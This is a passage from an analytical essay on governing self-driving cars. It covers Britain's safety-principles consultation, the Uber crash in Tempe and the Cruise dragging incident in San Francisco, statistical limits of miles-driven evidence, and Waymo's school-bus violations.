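The British process consulted more widely than Germany's ethics commission did. The Act requires the minister to consult organisations representing industry, road users and road safety. The call for evidence drew 80 replies, 65 of them from organisations, including 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers. No disability group replied, although several respondents worried that the cars might fail to recognise wheelchair users. Fifty-nine respondents answered a question about a principle of equality and fairness, and 85% of them wanted one.

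The department also paid for six workshops with 84 members of the public in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately, so people who mostly walk or take the bus could speak without motorists in the room. Participants watched a video about the technology, questioned an expert, and discussed road scenarios and what evidence of safety they would trust. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that 37.9% thought the careful and competent driver a reasonable benchmark beforehand and 72.6% did afterwards.

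That rise is weaker evidence of support than it appears, because some of the 72.6% may have approved a stricter standard than the one they will get. The organisers had shown participants a graph that placed careful and competent drivers above average ones, and scepticism faded once people understood the standard that way. The researchers recommend defining the standard as that of the very best drivers. The draft commits the government only to a standard above the average, and one participant in Stirling thought that half of all drivers already qualify.

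Drivers and non-drivers also understood "careful and competent" differently. Most drivers thought that the majority of British motorists met that description, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. A promise that self-driving cars will match careful and competent drivers may therefore reassure drivers but alarm non-drivers, who would be outside the car.

Participants hardly disagreed about who should set the standard, and none wanted companies to do it. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audit, and 16 chose real-world safety figures, the next most popular answer.

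Parliament's approval gives the statement a stronger claim to legitimacy than the consultations do. The first statement takes effect only if both Houses vote for it, and the minister cannot authorise any car until then. A revision, however, takes effect after 40 days unless one of the Houses objects, so a government could relax a principle without either House voting for the change. Parliament will also be voting on words such as "considerate" and "disproportionate", while officials and manufacturers decide what those words mean in metres and probabilities. Elected members will therefore not have decided how a car should act when it must endanger somebody.

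The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and by early December the government had apparently published neither a response nor a final statement. The government expects the full regime to be in place in the second half of 2027. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry association ITS UK supported the draft but asked for clear definitions and objective metrics, so at least some companies share the public's complaint about vagueness.

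A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses opened in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service, which the British company Wayve runs with Uber, did not use it. The cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, so the law requires a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

The government issues the permits, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that Transport for London should take over the permits entirely, because it already licenses ordinary taxis. Local control would give a say to the people who share the streets with the cars, but differing local standards could make it harder to build one car for the whole country. The committee was also unconvinced that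 safety results from American cities would hold on London's complex road network. One witness, Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, questioned the operators' safety claims.

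## The collisions in Tempe and San Francisco

American cities have more experience with driverless cars than London does, and investigators have reconstructed two collisions there almost second by second. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, which was 79% owned by General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Neither car had to choose between two victims. Much of what happened to the two women depended on settings that engineers had chosen long before, such as when the car may brake hard and what it does after a crash.

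### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo was approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, used the car's own data to reconstruct what followed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

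| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
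| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its past positions, but it discarded the past positions whenever the type changed. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. As a result, each time it reclassified a woman walking across the road, it treated her as a new object that would not get in the car's way.

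The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for jaywalkers. Uber knew that people crossed roads like this one. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

These prediction errors probably mattered more than anything that happened in the final second. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away. If the software had predicted that she would keep walking, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, even under Uber's limits on braking.

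### The second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or by increasing its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her or stop in time within those limits. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over.

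If the hazard remained after that second, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these settings mattered. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at a little over 30 mph. After the crash, Uber let its cars increase their braking four times as fast. With that change as well, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, a speed that a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

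The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on and 20 variations in the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British test with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle also ended with no collision or a much slower one.

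### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag or a shadow can injure its passengers or be hit from behind. The concern was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in the previous 18 months, and another vehicle had hit the test car from behind in 25 of them, although the NTSB does not report how many of those followed needless braking.

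A car that brakes more readily will miss fewer real hazards but raise more false alarms. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, M the harm from failing to brake for a real one, and F the harm from braking for a false one. Braking is better on average when

p · M > (1 − p) · F, or p > F / (F + M)

If the developers consider a missed pedestrian 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard is above about 0.1%. If they consider it only ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9%. Any threshold implies such a ratio, though the engineers who set it may never write the ratio down. The ratio is a value judgement, like the severities in Goodall's formula. It also distributes risk, because most of the harm from false alarms falls on passengers and following drivers, while most of the harm from missed hazards falls on pedestrians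 and cyclists.

The risk of false alarms is a reason to wait until a hazard is confirmed. It is a much weaker reason for not braking hard after the software had spent a second checking and the woman was still there. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable, but found that the rule against braking hard in an unavoidable crash made testing on public roads more dangerous.

Uber argued in its defence that the operator was the main safeguard. But while the car was moving that night, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least slow down.

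But the one-second delay could hardly have helped an operator who had not already noticed the danger, because the car did not alert her when the delay began. Drivers take about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to research reviewed by the engineering consultancy Exponent in a report that Cruise (2024) made public. Uber also had reason to doubt its operators' attention. It had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in the previous year, even though it checked infrequently, and it had cut the crew of each car from two to one so that it could test more cars.

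After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, and got Volvo's system working alongside its own. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. That suggests the original trade-off was a bad one, although by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where false alarms may be rarer.

### The pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco walked into a crosswalk against the signal and paused in the path of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi's software had been tracking her for more than half a minute and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. But according to Exponent's analysis, it had not accounted for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her, and the taxi kept going at about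 18 mph. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, too late for it to stop. The Nissan had hit her nearly three seconds before the taxi reached her, and a careful human driver in the taxi's position might have braked on seeing that collision.

The taxi ran the woman over and stopped, then drove on towards the kerb with her underneath. Fortune (2024) reported that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, which made the taxi try to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi reached 7.7 mph, and that its software did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. One of the taxi's cameras had her lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track her.

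Pulling over after a minor crash is usually sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another collision or block an ambulance. Cruise's safety report for 2022 described a similar rule for malfunctions. A car that could still drive would pull over to a safe place, and one that had completely lost its main driving system would stop in its lane.

Such a rule is troublesome after a collision because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If the car stays put unnecessarily, it holds up traffic and runs some risk of being hit, but if it moves when someone is underneath, it may kill her. By the same reasoning as for braking, even a small chance that somebody is under the car should be enough to keep it still. Cruise's rule depended instead on the software's best guess about the type of crash.

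Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the *ODI Resume* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Cruise explained that a car with the old software might pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", and said that a car with the new software would have stayed where it was. The old software had followed its rule given what it had detected, so a proof that it always obeyed the rule, like the proofs about the aircraft agent, would not have prevented the dragging.

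### What Cruise left out

Cruise's cameras had recorded the whole event. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman, including some of those who briefed officials that day. According to the report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, staff planned to play the full 45-second video in those briefings and, in their words, let the "video speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly or at all.

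The lawyers found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting early news stories that blamed their car for the first impact. At 1:22 a.m., the head of government affairs suggested opening the briefings with a four-second clip of the Nissan hitting the woman, to "establish clear fault of human driver". The lawyers found no evidence that anyone showed officials that clip. But journalists saw a video that ended just before the taxi hit her, and Cruise never told them about the dragging.

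Federal rules required Cruise to describe to the regulator in writing what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it filed one day after the crash and on 11 October. It first included the dragging on 3 November, a month after the crash.

Cruise disclosed the dragging to some authorities on 3 October. It sent the regulator the full video before filing the first report, and discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. Partly for this reason, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

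That conclusion now looks too generous. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors in which Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Companies sometimes make admissions in a settlement to avoid a trial, but the commissioned report also had clear limits. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers and no regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm also represented General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

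California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000, both for omissions from its reports. The pull-over rule itself led only to the recall. The NHTSA settlement also required Cruise to report regularly on traffic violations, software changes and the benchmarks it used to judge its safety, but the company had ceased operations by January 2025.

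### What miles driven can establish

Cruise described the collision as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. NHTSA later counted three injury collisions with pedestrians in Cruise's data, so Cruise may have used a narrower definition or a shorter period. Even if the claim was right, five million miles is too little driving to show much about deaths.

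Suppose deaths happen independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of none in n miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate λ at which the probability of no deaths, e^(−λn), falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n. At any higher rate, the probability of at least one death would be more than 95%.

After five million miles without a death, the upper bound is 60 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers in the United States is about 1.1, so the cars could still be more than 50 times as deadly as human drivers. To bring the bound down to 1.1, a fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death. Goodall's figure of 300 million is similar, although at the 99% confidence he used, this formula would require about 420 million. A single death raises the distance needed at 95% confidence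 to about 430 million miles. Somebody also has to decide whether to count a death if another driver hits a stationary robotaxi.

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the first operator to approach such distances. It passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA (2025). At that pace it would have reached about 240 million miles by December 2026, and its fleet appears to have grown since that autumn.

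Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster. In December 2025, Waymo said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). The comparison is the company's own, and Britain's transport department has noted that a fair human benchmark is hard to set. But the choice of benchmark alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, which means many pedestrians were probably safer around these cars.

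An average over the whole fleet can still hide a danger to a small group. Suppose 1% of road deaths involve children near school buses. To show by mileage alone that robotaxis are no deadlier to those children than human drivers are, the fleet would have to drive about 27 billion miles without such a death, 100 times the distance needed for road deaths overall. At two million miles a week, that would take about 260 years.

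Miles driven with old software are also weak evidence about new software. This matters because Waymo announced a recall over school buses in the same statement as its claim about pedestrians.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a student was crossing the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six more.

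The law had already made a clear value choice, and the difficulty was getting the cars to follow it every time. Waymo's recall covered software released on or after 20 August 2025, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. That suggests an update introduced the fault, a month after the fleet had passed 100 million miles.

Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made changes (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Being better than human drivers was also an undemanding standard, since some security videos show human drivers passing the buses alongside the robotaxis (Education Week, 2026). The British standard is a careful and competent driver,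 who would not pass the buses, so Waymo could not have met it merely by being better than the drivers in those videos.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation. Los Angeles's school district had documented no violations, which could mean that the cars behaved better there or that fewer people were checking.

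These violations would not have appeared in the injury figures. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). The violations became known because school districts had video of them. A better way to verify the fix would be to test each new release at many simulated and staged bus stops before it reaches the road, and to publish how often the car moves off too early.

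The NTSB opened its own investigation of the school bus incidents in January 2026 (School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026)). That month, NHTSA began investigating the Waymo collision with a child in Santa Monica. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car within two blocks of a school, at drop-off time, and suffered minor injuries (NHTSA (2026)). As with the parked van, the value choice is how much the car should slow down for people it cannot yet detect.

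### Who authorised the choices

Uber began testing in Arizona under an order from the state's governor that did not require companies to apply. The federal government had published guidance on automated driving but no mandatory standards, and even the safety self-assessment it asked for was voluntary. The NTSB found that the state transport department's weak oversight contributed to the crash. An elected governor had allowed the cars onto the road, but Uber alone decided that they would wait a second before braking.

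The woman who died had no say in that decision and almost certainly did not know about it. The NTSB found that she had broken state law by crossing where she did, and that drugs may have impaired her judgement. Those facts matter for deciding who was at fault in the crash, but they did not give Uber a right to decide how much risk to impose on everyone who crosses a road away from a crosswalk.

California required permits, so the public had more protection there. But granting a permit does not mean approving every rule in the software, and regulators can suspend a dangerous service promptly only if they know what its cars have done. Cruise left out the dragging, which delayed the authorities in judging its rule. The data existed, so a better recorder in the car would not have solved this problem.

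In Austin, the people at risk had a representative, the school district, which asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were being picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. The district said that Waymo refused, and Waymo did not explain why in its statement about the recall (CBT News). Police could issue citations afterwards, but Waymo still decided whether to keep driving past the schools. A permit could have let the school district suspend robotaxis near its bus stops until a fix had passed independent tests. Waymo would have lost a few hours of business a day, and the children's representatives would have had the power to refuse.
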